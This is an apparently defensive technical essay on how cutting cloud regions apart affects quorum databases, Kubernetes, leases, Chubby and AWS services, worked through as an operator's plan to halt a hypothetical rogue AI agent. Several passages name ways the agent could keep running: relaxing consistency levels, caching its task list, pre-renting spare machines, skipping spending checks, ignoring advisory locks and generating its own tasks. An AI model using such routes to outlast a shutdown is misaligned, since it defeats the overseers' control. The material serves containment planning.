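An operator can't tell the layout from the product's name, because each customer chooses it. Spanner appears in three rows of the table and CockroachDB in two. In TiDB, even two tables in the same cluster can have different layouts. PingCAP's examples include one policy that puts a table's three replicas in different regions and another that keeps all three in us-east-1. Separating the regions would stop writes to the first table but wouldn't affect the second.

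### Databases made of many groups

So far each database has been one consensus group. Large databases divide their data into shards, each with its own voters. Google Cloud's *Life of reads and writes* explains that in Spanner, which calls its shards splits, each split can accept writes as long as a majority of its own voters are up. The operator has to apply the test to every shard, because a cut may stop writes to some shards but not others.

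Suppose the agent keeps its task list in a database that covers five regions. Each shard has three voters in three different regions, and the database uses all ten possible sets of three regions equally often. Now the operator cuts two of the regions off from the other three.

A shard is writable from the small side if at least two of its voters are there. The small side has only two regions, so the shard must have a voter in both, with its last voter in any of the other three. This covers three of the ten arrangements, or 30% of the shards. Seven arrangements, or 70% of the shards, are writable from the large side. One has all its voters there, and six have two voters there (three ways to choose the pair, times two for the region of the remaining voter).

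The two figures add up to 100% because a two-way cut never stops a group of three. If claiming a task means changing a single row, the agent's machines on the small side can claim 30% of the tasks and those on the large side can claim the other 70%. Together they can still complete the whole list without claiming any task twice.

Some operations change several rows at once, in a transaction that must succeed completely or not at all. If the rows are in different shards, the transaction needs every one of those shards to be writable from the same side. For five shards whose placements are independent of one another, the chance of that on the large side is

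0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

or about 17%. On the small side it is 0.3⁵, or roughly one in 400. A workload that depends on large transactions would come close to stopping, and one that changes a single row at a time would hardly slow down.

Independence is a strong assumption. If all five rows have the same placement, perhaps because they belong to one customer's table, they are either all writable or all blocked, and the transaction's chance of success goes back up to 70%. If the database has ten shards, one for each arrangement, and the transaction touches five different ones, the chance is 21 in 252, or about 8%. In a standard Spanner configuration, all the splits of a database have their voters in the same regions, so the question doesn't come up.

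Cutting the five regions into more parts stops more shards, but not as many as one might expect.

| Sizes of the parts, in regions | Shards still writable | Shards stopped | Best chance for a transaction on five independent shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 100%, all from the larger part | None | 100% |
| 3 and 2 | 70% and 30% | None | 17% |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 70%, all from the largest part | 30% | 17% |
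| 2, 2 and 1 | 30% from each pair | 40% | 0.2% |
| 2, 1, 1 and 1 | 30%, all from the pair | 70% | 0.2% |
| Five single regions | None | 100% | None |

With three voters per shard, the 2-2-1 cut leaves 60% of the shards writable. It would have stopped all writes if the same database had given each shard five voters, one in every region. Ten links join the five regions, and the operator must cut all ten to stop every three-voter shard. If one link survives, the two regions it joins can still write to 30% of the database.

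### When two votes are enough

The test relies on writes needing a majority, and some protocols do not require that. Howard, Malkhi and Spiegelman (2016), in *Flexible Paxos*, proved that ordinary Paxos is stricter than it needs to be. Two write quorums need not share a voter, and neither do two election quorums. It is enough that every election quorum overlaps every write quorum:

*election quorum* + *write quorum* > *n*

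With six voters, an election quorum of five and a write quorum of two satisfy the rule, because they add up to seven. A leader can then commit a write as soon as one follower has stored it. This is safe because any five voters who elect a new leader include at least one of the two that stored the write, and the new leader learns of it from that voter, as in ordinary Paxos.

Suppose the six voters are spread 2-2-2 over Virginia, Ireland and Oregon, with the leader in Virginia. Under ordinary Paxos the quorum would be four, so separating the three regions would stop writes. Here two votes are enough to commit, so the leader and the other voter in Virginia can go on committing writes indefinitely. If only Virginia is cut off, the four voters outside would elect a new leader and take over in an ordinary group, but here they are one vote short, so writes continue in Virginia.

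But if the leader crashes while the regions are apart, no other machine can replace it until five voters are back in contact. An operator who had already separated the regions could stop the whole group by switching off either of the two machines in Virginia. A group whose leader steps down when it loses contact with a majority, as etcd's does, would stop without the operator switching off a machine.

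Which cuts stop writes depends on the size of the write quorum. In an example from Howard and colleagues, a group of ten machines needs only three for a write if elections require eight. They also point out that an even-sized group can lower its write quorum by one without changing its election quorum. With four voters, an election still takes three but a write takes only two, so the leader's side can keep writing after a two-two split that would stop an ordinary group of four. Spanner requires a majority of voters for every write, so neither arrangement applies to it.

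Sometimes whether writes can continue depends on which voters survive, not just how many. Howard and colleagues describe 20 voters arranged in a grid of five columns and four rows, where an election needs every voter in some row and a write needs every voter in some column. Every row crosses every column, so the overlap rule holds.

If each column is in its own region, each of the five regions has a complete write quorum, and the leader's region keeps writing even if the operator separates all five. If each row is in its own region instead, each of the four regions has five voters, one from each column. Isolating any one region then splits every column, so all writes stop, although 15 of the 20 voters can still communicate.

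### When some voters may lie

If the agent has taken over some of the machines, their voters may no longer follow the protocol. Such a voter could report to one leader that it has stored an entry and report to another that it has stored a different one. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presented a protocol that tolerates such faults and is fast enough to use.

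Suppose up to *f* of a group's *n* voters may be dishonest. Those voters may stay silent, so the group must be able to proceed with only *n* − *f* replies. But the silent voters may instead be honest and slow, in which case *f* of the replies may be false. The honest replies must outnumber the false ones, so *n* − 2*f* must be greater than *f*, and *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1.

A group of seven can therefore tolerate two dishonest voters. Its quorum is 2*f* + 1, or five. Any two quorums share at least three voters, at most two of whom are dishonest, so they share at least one honest voter. With the ordinary quorum of four, two quorums might share only one voter, and if that voter lied, the group could commit two conflicting entries. This protection fails if the agent controls three of the seven voters.

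The larger quorum makes the Byzantine group easier to stop. If a cut splits seven voters into four and three, an ordinary group keeps writing on the side with four, but a Byzantine group needs five votes and stops on both sides. One cut is therefore enough even though seven is an odd number, but the operator has to put it in the right place, because a split into five and two lets the five keep writing.

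Xie, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Cassandra*, tested a larger case with 31 replicas spread over four regions, three with eight replicas and one with seven. A system of this size tolerates ten dishonest voters and has a quorum of 21. Every protocol they tested kept committing when they cut off ten replicas, but none of the existing protocols could commit anything once they cut off an eleventh, leaving 20.

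The same numbers show which regional cuts would stop writes. Isolating a region with eight voters leaves 23, two more than the quorum, so writes continue. Separating two regions from the other two leaves 16 voters on one side and 15 on the other, so neither side has a quorum and writes stop. An ordinary majority group of 31 could still accept writes after that cut, because its quorum is 16.

Protocols of this type mostly run permissioned blockchains, which are shared ledgers with a fixed list of members. An operator is less likely to find them in a standard cloud database. Some also give voters unequal weight, so counting machines can give a badly wrong result. Gnan, Kapitza and Berger (2026), in *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN*, compared several such schemes in a simulated network of 16 replicas spread across every inhabited continent.

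One scheme gives extra weight to well-connected machines. With six voters, one of whom may be dishonest, it gives two voters a weight of three and the other four a weight of one, and a quorum needs a total weight of seven. If the operator cuts the six into three and three with both heavy voters on the same side, that side has a weight of seven and keeps writing. If the heavy voters are on opposite sides, each side has a weight of five and both stop.

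Another scheme lets only a committee vote. In a group of 16 machines built to tolerate one dishonest voter, the committee has four members and any three make a quorum. Cutting off the other 12 machines would not stop writes. In the version that Gnan and colleagues tested, the software measures the delays between machines while it runs and picks the fastest set for the committee. The fastest machines are usually close together, so the votes tend to be in neighbouring regions, where a cut between distant regions cannot separate them. The committee can also change from one hour to the next, so an operator working from last week's list might cut in the wrong place.

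Xie and colleagues designed a protocol, also called Cassandra but distinct from the well-known database, that weakens the stop in a different way. It still needs 2*f* + 1 votes to make an entry final, but with only *f* + 1 votes it lets the voters put an entry in a provisional order and act on it at once. After the researchers cut off one more replica than the other protocols could tolerate, this protocol went on processing provisional entries at a rate only 15% lower than before.

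In the group of seven, *f* + 1 is three. After a cut into four and three, both sides have enough votes to continue provisionally. Their histories may conflict until the links return and the voters settle on one. A bank could not pay out money on that basis, but an agent that can tolerate repeating a few tasks could keep using the list on both sides of the cut.

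## Sorting services by whether they stop or keep accepting writes

Counting votes helps only with services that require a vote before accepting a write. DynamoDB's default mode requires no vote between regions, and many other databases can run the same way. An operator therefore has to find out which of a workload's services would stop after a cut and which would keep accepting writes and reconcile the differences later.

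### The CAP theorem

The best-known result about this choice is the CAP theorem, named for consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Eric Brewer proposed it as a conjecture in 2000. Gilbert and Lynch defined its terms exactly and proved it in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*.

Their theorem is that no system can guarantee both consistency and availability for a piece of data that clients can read and write, if the network connecting its machines may lose any number of messages. Consistency means that every operation appears to happen at a single instant, as if one machine handled all the requests in turn. A read that starts after a write has finished must therefore return that write's value or a later one. Availability means that every request to a working machine eventually gets a response.

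To prove it, suppose that some system guarantees both, and that the data starts with the value *v*₀. Suppose also that the machines are in two groups, *G*₁ and *G*₂, and the network loses every message between them. A client writes a new value in *G*₁, and availability requires the write to finish. Another client then reads the data in *G*₂, and availability requires an answer. The machines in *G*₂ have received the same messages as if nobody had written anything, so they answer *v*₀. But the write had already finished, so consistency requires the new value. In the bank example, the Irish replica makes this mistake when it still shows $100 after the withdrawal in Virginia.

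Gilbert and Lynch proved the same result for machines that have clocks, on a network that either delivers a message within a known time or loses it. But clocks let a system limit its wrong answers to periods when the network is losing messages. Without clocks, a machine can't tell a lost message from a late one, so even a slow network can cause a wrong answer.

### What the theorem leaves out

Engineers often use the theorem to label databases CP or AP, according to whether they keep consistency or availability during a partition. The CP label is a poor guide to what a cut will do, because it fits both a service that stops everywhere and one that stops only on the smaller side. If the operator isolates Virginia, for example, voters A and B can no longer answer requests, so the agent's task list is unavailable by Gilbert and Lynch's definition. C, D and E, however, go on assigning tasks.

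In *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, Kleppmann (2015) finds other problems with the definitions. Availability has no time limit, so a service that takes a week to reply still counts as available. A machine that has failed doesn't have to reply, so a system could meet the definition by crashing every machine on the smaller side. The proof also needs partitions that can last forever. If every partition eventually ends, a database can be both consistent and available by waiting for the repair and then answering correctly. On this reading, an operator who plans to reconnect the regions after six hours would not have made the task list unavailable. Kleppmann concludes that engineers should stop using the theorem to reason about real systems.

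Twelve years after proposing the theorem, Brewer described all three properties as "more continuous than binary", according to the survey *NoSQL Databases* (2020). Kleppmann objects that the theorem as proved doesn't allow for degrees, because an algorithm either guarantees a property or doesn't. He calls Brewer's version a rule of thumb at best.

The rule of thumb is probably more useful to an operator. Gilbert and Lynch note in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* that designers often divide a large system into parts that make different choices. One application may keep its payments in a database that stops accepting writes when it loses quorum, and its shopping baskets in one that continues to accept them, so an auditor has to classify each store separately.

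### The everyday cost of consistency

Partitions are rare, but the distance between replicas slows a consistent database even when the network is working. The database researcher Daniel Abadi summed this up as PACELC, under which a designer trades availability against consistency during a partition, and latency (the time a request takes) against consistency the rest of the time.

In a talk that Kazuya transcribes in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, two AWS engineers said that a write takes perhaps 20 milliseconds to get from Virginia to Ohio and a couple of hundred to reach Tokyo. When they ran DynamoDB from a laptop in Las Vegas, reads that had to reflect the latest write in any region took about 200 milliseconds, and reads that reflected only the local region took about 70.

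The delay is similar in Cosmos DB, a database from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft promises that 99% of writes will finish within 10 milliseconds, except in accounts that keep several regions strongly consistent. For those accounts, the limit is twice the round-trip time between the two most distant regions, plus 10 milliseconds, or 310 milliseconds for a round trip of 150. Microsoft blocks strong consistency by default for accounts whose regions are more than 5,000 miles apart, so the most widely spread databases are the least likely to stop accepting writes when an operator cuts the links.

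Kleppmann suggests thinking of a partition as a very long delay. If a database waits for a distant region before it confirms a write, the wait grows from milliseconds to however long the cut lasts. The cut doesn't affect writes to a database that confirms them without waiting.

An operator can test for this before cutting anything by timing writes. If a database in Virginia confirms writes in 5 milliseconds, it can't be waiting for Ohio, so cutting the link to Ohio won't stop those writes straight away. They may still stop later, because some databases don't wait for other regions at first but stop accepting writes if those regions fall too far behind. A slow write is weaker evidence that the database is waiting for another region, since the machine may just be busy.

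### Stores that need agreement between regions

DynamoDB's strong mode, which needs two of its three regions to store each write, can stop some reads as well. A strongly consistent read adds a marker to the journal, the shared log of writes, and waits for the marker to come back, by which time the region has received every earlier write. An isolated region can't add to the journal, so it can't complete such a read. It can still return whatever its local copy contains, according to AWS's *Using DynamoDB global tables*.

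The engineers also said that if only the link between Virginia and Ohio breaks, journal entries go through Oregon instead, and all three regions keep accepting reads and writes, though more slowly.

In a Cosmos DB account with strong consistency, one region accepts writes and normally waits for all the others. If a region stops responding, the service can drop it from the quorum as long as a majority of the regions remain. An account with three or four regions can therefore lose one, and an account with five can lose two. Isolating one region of three shouldn't stop writes permanently, but separating all three from one another should.

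Microsoft's *Disaster recovery guidance for Azure Cosmos DB* says that with only two regions, losing the second region disrupts both reads and writes until a person or an automatic failover takes that region offline.

### Stores that accept writes on every side and merge later

Amazon's Dynamo, a different system from DynamoDB, was an early and influential store of this kind. Any replica can accept a write, and the customer chooses how many replicas must confirm a write (*W*) and how many must answer a read (*R*). If *W* + *R* is greater than the number of replicas, every read reaches at least one replica that has the latest confirmed write. With smaller values, the store can keep working when fewer replicas are reachable, but a read may miss recent changes.

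Dynamo can also use a sloppy quorum. If some of the usual replicas are out of reach, other machines store the write and pass it on later. These machines count toward the quorum even though they don't normally hold the data, so the two sides of a cut can assemble separate quorums, without the overlap that protects a Raft group.

The open-source database Cassandra borrows much of this design. AxonOps, which sells tools for running Cassandra, lists hinted handoff as Cassandra's counterpart to the sloppy quorum. In hinted handoff, a machine keeps a note of a write it couldn't deliver. Apache Cassandra's *Dynamo* describes a choice of consistency levels that set how many replies a write must wait for. Suppose a customer keeps nine replicas, three each in Virginia, Ireland and Oregon.

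| Cassandra level | Replies needed for a write | Only Ireland isolated | All three regions separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONE | Any 1 | Writes continue everywhere | Writes continue everywhere |
| LOCAL_QUORUM | 2 of the 3 in the local region | Writes continue everywhere | Writes continue everywhere |
| QUORUM | 5 of all 9 | Writes fail in Ireland only | Writes fail everywhere |
| EACH_QUORUM | 2 in every region | Writes fail everywhere | Writes fail everywhere |

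Writes at EACH_QUORUM are easier to stop than writes to an ordinary majority group, because isolating any one region is enough. At the looser level ANY, a write can succeed even if no replica is reachable, as long as a note of it is stored.

But a Cassandra customer chooses the consistency level for each operation. If the agent's QUORUM writes start to fail, its software can retry them at LOCAL_QUORUM. The operator would be relying on the agent to keep a setting it could change in one line of code.

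Consistency is harder to relax in DynamoDB and Cosmos DB. A DynamoDB customer chooses the consistency mode when creating a global table and can't change it afterwards. A Cosmos DB customer can relax consistency for a single request, but only for reads. An account with strong consistency still sends every write to every region, so the agent would have to change the setting for the whole account.

Apache Cassandra also offers "lightweight transactions", which are consistent in the CAP theorem's sense. If the agent needs that consistency across all its regions, it can't use these transactions to claim tasks on both sides of a cut.

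#### What happens to conflicting writes

Suppose the agent keeps its task list in a DynamoDB global table in the default mode. A machine claims a task with a conditional write, which in effect means "give me task 42 if nobody has it". AWS checks the condition only against the copy in the local region. If three regions are cut off from each other, one machine in each region can claim task 42.

When the links return, the claim with the latest timestamp replaces the other two. AWS doesn't record such conflicts in its monitoring service or its audit log, so an investigator who looked only at the repaired table would see one claim and couldn't tell that three machines had done the work.

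This does little to slow the agent. At worst, each region works through the whole list, so every task is done three times. The agent can avoid this duplication by assigning each region the task numbers that leave a different remainder when divided by three.

A partial cut affects the default mode differently from the strong mode. The default mode sends changes directly between each pair of regions and doesn't relay them through a third. If only the link between Virginia and Ohio breaks, a change made in Virginia reaches Oregon but not Ohio, and all three regions still accept writes.

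Keeping only the latest entry can lose information. In one demonstration, the AWS engineers raised a counter five times in each of three regions at once. In the default mode, all three copies ended with the same value, as if only one region's increments had happened. In the strong mode, the count reached 15.

A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, stores data so that copies can merge in any order and reach the same result. A CRDT counter keeps a separate tally for each region. To merge two copies, it takes the higher figure for each region and adds them up, so three regions with tallies of 5 give a total of 15 without a vote. Cassandra treats each row as a simple CRDT in which the latest timestamp wins, whereas Dynamo could keep both conflicting versions and let the application choose.

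Merging writes after regions reconnect cannot enforce a limit that depends on what the other region was doing, such as running only one machine per task or not overdrawing a bank account. A workload that needs such limits has to stop accepting writes while the regions are disconnected or risk breaking them.

### A primary with copies that follow

Many databases accept writes in one region, the primary, and copy them to the others afterwards. If the primary is in Virginia and the operator isolates Virginia, machines there can still read and write. Machines in Ireland and Oregon can read old data but can't write until someone promotes one of their copies of the database to primary. Separating all three regions has the same result, since the primary accepts writes without waiting for a reply from the others.

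In Cosmos DB accounts with one write region and a consistency level weaker than strong, three of the four replicas in that region must store a change, and the other regions receive it later. If the write region goes down, automatic failover can take an hour or more.

Object storage, which holds whole files, behaves similarly if it accepts an upload in one region and copies the file to another later. After a cut, uploads still succeed, but the files aren't copied until the links return. If both regions accept uploads under the same file names, the store also has to resolve the conflicts then.

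Cosmos DB's bounded staleness setting can slow or stop writes some time after a cut. The customer limits how far other regions may fall behind, and the database throttles writes once the lag passes that limit. In an account with several regions, the lowest limit a customer can set is 100,000 writes or 300 seconds, whichever comes first. If the agent's 200 machines each make two writes a minute, they make 2,000 in five minutes, so the time limit applies first. Writes would continue normally for five minutes after the cut and then slow down or stop. Isolating a single read region could be enough to trigger this, unless someone removed that region from the account.

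### Services that live in one region

An ordinary DynamoDB table, like a regional Spanner database, keeps all its copies in one region and continues to work there when that region is cut off from others. If the table is in Oregon, machines in Virginia and Ireland can't write to it or read even old data from it, because they have no local copy.

| Arrangement across three regions | In Ireland, if only Ireland is isolated | In the other two regions | All three separated |
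|---|---|---|---|
| One voter in each region | Writes stop | Writes continue | Writes stop everywhere |
| Writes accepted anywhere, merged later | Writes continue | Writes continue | Writes continue everywhere |
| Primary in Virginia, copies follow | Old data only | Writes continue | Writes continue in Virginia only |
| The same, with bounded staleness | Old data only | Writes continue, then slow or stop | Writes continue in Virginia, then slow or stop |
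| Everything in Virginia | No access | Writes continue | Only Virginia has access |

Judging by product defaults, most multi-region databases in DynamoDB and Cosmos DB would probably keep accepting writes in at least one region if the regions were cut apart. DynamoDB global tables keep accepting writes in their default mode. AWS introduced a strong mode in June 2025, but customers can convert only empty tables to it, so older global tables must still be in the default mode, apart from any created during an earlier trial. Microsoft says session consistency, which waits only for replicas in the local region, is the most widely used level in Cosmos DB, but gives no percentage.

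### An audit of six dependencies

Suppose the rogue agent relies on six services from the provider that is about to separate its regions. The operator has found each service's settings.

| Dependency | How it is set up | After a three-way cut |
|---|---|---|
| Task list | Five Raft voters, 2-2-1 | Frozen everywhere |
| Results | DynamoDB global table, default mode | Writes continue everywhere |
| Working notes | Cassandra, three replicas in each region, LOCAL_QUORUM | Writes continue everywhere |
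| Output files | Object storage in each region, copied to the others later | Uploads continue everywhere |
| Settings | Primary in Virginia, copies in Ireland and Oregon | Writes continue in Virginia only |
| Spending record | Ordinary DynamoDB table in Oregon | Works in Oregon only |

Only the task list freezes in every region. The other five services still accept writes in at least one region, so anyone judging the cut by the number of frozen services would think it had failed.

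The order in which the agent uses these services matters. Each of its 200 machines claims a task, reads the settings from the nearest copy, works for ten minutes, saves its notes and output file, records the result, and then claims another task. The agent checks the spending record only before renting more machines.

Machine 12 is four minutes into a task when the operator cuts the links. It works for another six minutes and saves everything. Then it tries to claim a new task, gets no reply and tries again. Within about ten minutes, all 200 machines are still running and nearly all their storage works, but none of them has a task to work on.

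The delay could be much longer. If each machine claimed 50 tasks at a time, it could have up to 500 minutes of work left, or more than eight hours. The agent might also stop asking for permission to take tasks. If its machines had saved a copy of the list, each could take the tasks that matched its own number and record the results as usual. The operator can tell from the database settings that the task list will freeze, but has to read the agent's code to find out whether the agent can work without it.

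The same cut affects renting machines differently. The agent checks the spending record before renting another machine, and only the machines in Oregon can read that record, so only they can complete the check. If the agent skipped the check, being unable to read the record would not prevent it from renting.

An auditor also has to check what each service depends on. Microsoft (2025) explains that each regional control plane for Cosmos DB keeps its records in its own Cosmos DB database, which it copies to two more regions with strong consistency. If a cut separated those three regions from one another, a customer whose account accepts writes in every region should still be able to write data, but the control plane should be unable to record changes to the account, and nothing in the customer's settings would reveal this.

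## What keeps running after writes stop

The agent's 200 machines ran out of tasks after the cut, but losing the task list didn't stop any programs. The cloud software that starts and stops other programs often keeps its records in a consensus group too, so the same cut can disable it.

### A Kubernetes cluster that has lost etcd

Kubernetes runs programs in containers, which it groups into pods, and keeps its records in etcd. On each machine, a program called the kubelet starts and manages the pods. A central scheduler assigns each new pod to a machine, and central controllers replace pods that disappear.

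Suppose the agent runs as 200 pods, one per machine, in a cluster that covers all three regions. etcd's five voting members are split 2-2-1 across those regions. The operator then cuts the regions off from one another, and etcd loses its quorum.

After losing quorum, the cluster cannot make changes. No new pods can be scheduled, although pods already assigned to a machine "might continue to run", according to the Kubernetes documentation. An older version of the guide to OKD, an open-source platform built on Kubernetes, states more firmly that running applications are unaffected, though nobody can scale them or change how they are deployed.

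The pods keep running because the kubelet and the software that runs containers are on the same machine as the pods. The kubelet can restart a crashed container without writing to etcd first. But if the whole machine fails, no scheduler can move its pods elsewhere, so the agent can't replace the pods it loses or add new ones. Prometheus Operator's *Etcd No Leader*, a guide for engineers who receive that alert, warns that the cluster can't carry out the operations that keep workloads healthy.

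Deleting a pod is also a write, so if the operator tells Kubernetes to delete the agent's pods, the command fails, and someone has to stop the pods on the machines themselves.

#### A partial cut can add copies

Kubernetes uses leases to find out which machines are alive and to choose a leader among its central programs. The defaults below come from the Kubernetes pages *kube-controller-manager*, *Node Status* and *Nodes*.

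| Event | Default timing |
|---|---|
| A machine renews its lease | Every 10 seconds |
| A controller marks a silent machine as unreachable | After 50 seconds |
| The controller starts evicting that machine's pods | 5 minutes later |
| A leader tries again after failing to renew its lease | Every 2 seconds |
| A leader that can't renew stops leading | After 10 seconds |
| Another candidate may take over | 15 seconds after it last saw a renewal |

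A machine's lease only signals that the machine is alive, so nothing on it has to stop when the lease expires. The controller requests the pods' eviction, but an unreachable kubelet can't receive the request, and the pods keep running.

If the operator isolates only Ireland, where the agent has 80 of its machines, etcd still has a quorum in Virginia and Oregon. The controller there marks the Irish machines as unreachable after 50 seconds and starts evicting their pods five minutes later, one machine every ten seconds. If Ireland counts as a single zone, the controller reaches the last machine about 19 minutes after the cut. Kubernetes usually starts a replacement for each evicted pod if the other regions have room. The agent would then have 280 pods, with 200 in Virginia and Oregon and the original 80 still in Ireland.

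The three-way cut doesn't cause evictions, because the controller can't record them without etcd. The controller also evicts nothing if every machine in every zone looks unhealthy, since that pattern suggests a fault in its own connection.

### Leases that make the holder stop

Some leases do require a program to stop. Suppose the agent has a planner, a program that assigns work to the other machines, and must never have two planners acting at once. Several machines each hold a copy of the planner, and a copy may act only while it has a lease.

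When a cut separates the planner from the service that granted its lease, the two can't exchange messages. The planner has to stop on its own, using only its clock, and the service has to use its own clock to determine when the planner has stopped and another copy can start.

Let the planner stop once its own clock has counted *D* seconds without a renewal, and let the service reassign the lease once its clock has counted *L* seconds. If the service's clock runs at most *ρ* times as fast as the planner's, two planners never overlap as long as

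*ρD* < *L*

With the Kubernetes defaults, *D* is 10 and *L* is 15, so the rule holds until one clock runs about 1.5 times as fast as the other. The clocks don't have to show the same time of day, since each only measures elapsed seconds. According to the documentation for the Kubernetes leader-election library on pkg.go.dev (2024), the library tolerates clocks that show different times but not clocks that run at arbitrarily different speeds, and it doesn't guarantee a single leader.

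When etcd loses its quorum, no one can renew any of these leases. The scheduler and the main controllers stop leading after about ten seconds, and no other copy can take over. Customers can use the same kind of lease in their own programs, according to Kubernetes' *Leases*. If the agent's planner uses one, it stops too, but only if the programmer wrote it to stop when it can't renew the lease. This is the most direct way that losing coordination stops work.

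### Chubby's 57 seconds

*The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes Google's lock service, which gives its users more time. A Chubby installation, or cell, usually has five replicas, one of which is the master. A program that uses Chubby opens a session with the master, and its locks remain valid while the session lasts.

The program's Chubby library keeps a session alive by sending the master a KeepAlive message. The master holds its reply until the session's lease has almost run out, then extends the lease, normally by 12 seconds. The library then sends the next KeepAlive straight away.

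Suppose the planner runs on machine 12 and holds a Chubby lock. The cell's five replicas are in five different regions, and the master is in a different region from the planner. The operator cuts all five regions off from one another just after a reply reaches machine 12.

| Time after the cut | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The planner's lease has 12 seconds left. The library's next KeepAlive gets no answer. |
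| A few seconds | The master can't renew its own lease from the other replicas, so it stops being master. No replica can win an election. |
| Just under 12 seconds | The planner's lease runs out on machine 12's clock. The library empties its cache, blocks the planner's calls to Chubby and sends a "jeopardy" warning. |
| 12 to 57 seconds | During this 45-second grace period, the planner can pause while the library looks for a master. |
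| About 57 seconds | The library gives up, reports that the session has expired and returns errors for the blocked calls. |

The library counts slightly less than 12 seconds to allow for the reply's time on the network and for a master whose clock runs fast. Chubby therefore requires a known limit on how much faster the master's clock can run than the client's (see the formula above).

If the cut had come just before a renewal, the planner would have had almost no lease left, and its session would have ended after about 45 seconds. An overloaded master may grant leases of around 60 seconds, which would extend the session to about 105 seconds. If the operator reconnects the regions and a new master answers within the grace period, the session continues after a pause.

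No other program can take the planner's lock in the meantime. The master runs each session's official timer, so the timers stop when there is no master. After the repair, the new master assumes that each session had the longest lease the previous master could have granted.

The warning doesn't force the planner to stop, though. Chubby's locks are advisory, which means they stop other programs from taking the same lock but don't block access to what the lock is meant to protect. A planner that ignores both the warning and the expiry can keep computing and sending instructions to any machine it can reach.

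Google's own programs responded to Chubby outages in different ways. Burrows and his colleagues recorded 61 outages in a sample of cells over a few weeks. Of these, 52 lasted less than 30 seconds, too short to affect most applications much. But many developers wrote their applications to crash whenever Chubby reported a change of master, and one team's system of hundreds of machines began a recovery lasting tens of minutes each time. Google responded by reviewing how teams planned to use Chubby and giving them libraries that shielded their applications from outages. An operator who hopes an outage will crash the agent is therefore relying on the kind of mistake that careful engineers remove.

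Most Chubby cells would keep working if regions were cut apart, because each cell normally sits inside one data centre. Burrows describes one exception, a global cell with replicas in widely separated parts of the world. The global cell holds access control lists, which the other cells copy. A cell that can't reach it keeps its last copy, so the agent would keep any access it already had.

### Designing machines to outlast their managers

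The Amazon Builders' Library article *Static stability using Availability Zones* explains how AWS made running EC2 machines statically stable, meaning that they keep working when the control plane fails. To launch a virtual machine, the control plane has to find a physical server, allocate a network connection, prepare a disk, generate credentials, install firewall rules, record all this in several databases and send the settings to the server. A machine already running mostly needs to send and receive network traffic and use its disk.

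AWS keeps a copy of the routing information on each physical server. If the control plane fails, the server may miss updates, such as a new firewall rule, but it continues to carry the traffic it could carry before. If an operator tries to block the agent's traffic after the failure, the new rule may not reach the server.

A virtual machine can even reboot without the control plane, according to AWS. Its disks and stored files also remain available. A Kubernetes pod on that machine may not restart as easily, because the kubelet normally gets its list of pods from the cluster's central server.

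AWS builds its own services so that they don't need new machines in an emergency. A service in three zones rents 50% more capacity than it needs, so each zone runs at about two-thirds of its tested load. If one zone fails, the other two can carry all the work. The agent could also prepare for a cut by renting spare machines in advance, and a freeze on new machines would then have little effect on it.

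Some AWS customers also keep AWS hardware, known as Outposts, in their own buildings, while the control plane stays in a region. AWS's *Zonal services* advises these customers to use static stability so that their systems can withstand an interruption of the network link to that region, which is the kind of cut the operator has in mind.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

An accident in Northern Virginia tested this design on a large scale. Late on October 19, 2025, two copies of a program that maintains DynamoDB's network addresses interfered with each other and left the service's regional name with no addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how systems that needed to open a new connection to DynamoDB in that region could not reach it. The cause was the missing addresses, not a partition or a loss of quorum.

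EC2 was one of those systems. A management program holds a lease on each physical server and has to complete a check with the server every few minutes. These checks require DynamoDB. They began to fail at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and the leases gradually ran out over the next two and a half hours.

AWS needs a lease on an EC2 server to make changes to it, but virtual machines already running there don't depend on the lease. Servers without a lease couldn't accept new virtual machines, so customers who tried to launch one got an "insufficient capacity" error. The virtual machines already on those servers stayed healthy throughout.

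Launches didn't fully return to normal until 14 hours after the outage began, although DynamoDB's addresses were missing for less than three. Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., and the management program began renewing leases across the whole region at once. There were so many leases to renew that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the program, and every server had a lease again by 5:28 a.m. New machines then had trouble connecting to the network because of another backlog, and launches didn't fully recover until 1:50 p.m.

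For an operator, this is encouraging evidence that losing one coordination store can, for most of a day, stop an agent from renting more machines. It is also the clearest evidence that the agent's existing machines will keep running.

Queries to Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large datasets, did fail during the first few hours because Redshift needs DynamoDB to process them. Some clusters then stayed down because the credentials on their machines expired, which triggered an automated replacement of those machines. EC2 couldn't launch the replacements, so the clusters were stuck halfway through the change and couldn't answer queries. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 a.m. on October 21, more than 28 hours after the trouble began.

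Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, lost capacity in a similar way. Faulty health checks led automation to terminate some of its machines while EC2 launches were still impaired, leaving parts of the service with too few machines.

An operator could look for the same weaknesses in the agent's setup. Credentials that expire after an hour act much like a lease. If the service that renews them can't be reached, the agent's machines lose access to storage and other services one by one. Programs that need only their own memory and processor aren't affected.

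### Running a model

Inference can largely continue after writes stop, because a model needs no shared database once a server has loaded its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) into memory. A model too large for one machine has to pass data between several, but these are normally close together, so a cut between regions doesn't separate them.

The agent could therefore keep running its model in all three regions after the cut. It would run short of tasks from its list, but a capable model can generate new ones. The agent would be more vulnerable if its 200 machines ran only scripts and sent every query to a model in Virginia. The cut would then immediately leave its machines in Ireland and Oregon without a model, whether or not any database lost its quorum.

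### Training inside one region

Training needs much more communication than inference. At each step of the standard method, many copies of a model process different data, exchange their gradients (the corrections calculated from that data) and apply the same update. *Agora* (2026) describes this as a sequence of global barriers, because no copy can start the next step until the exchange is complete.

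If all of a job's copies are in one region, they can keep exchanging data when regions are cut apart. The job may still depend on a scheduler to supply replacement machines and on a store for checkpoints, the saved states it can restart from. If the cut freezes the scheduler, the job continues until a machine fails and needs replacing.

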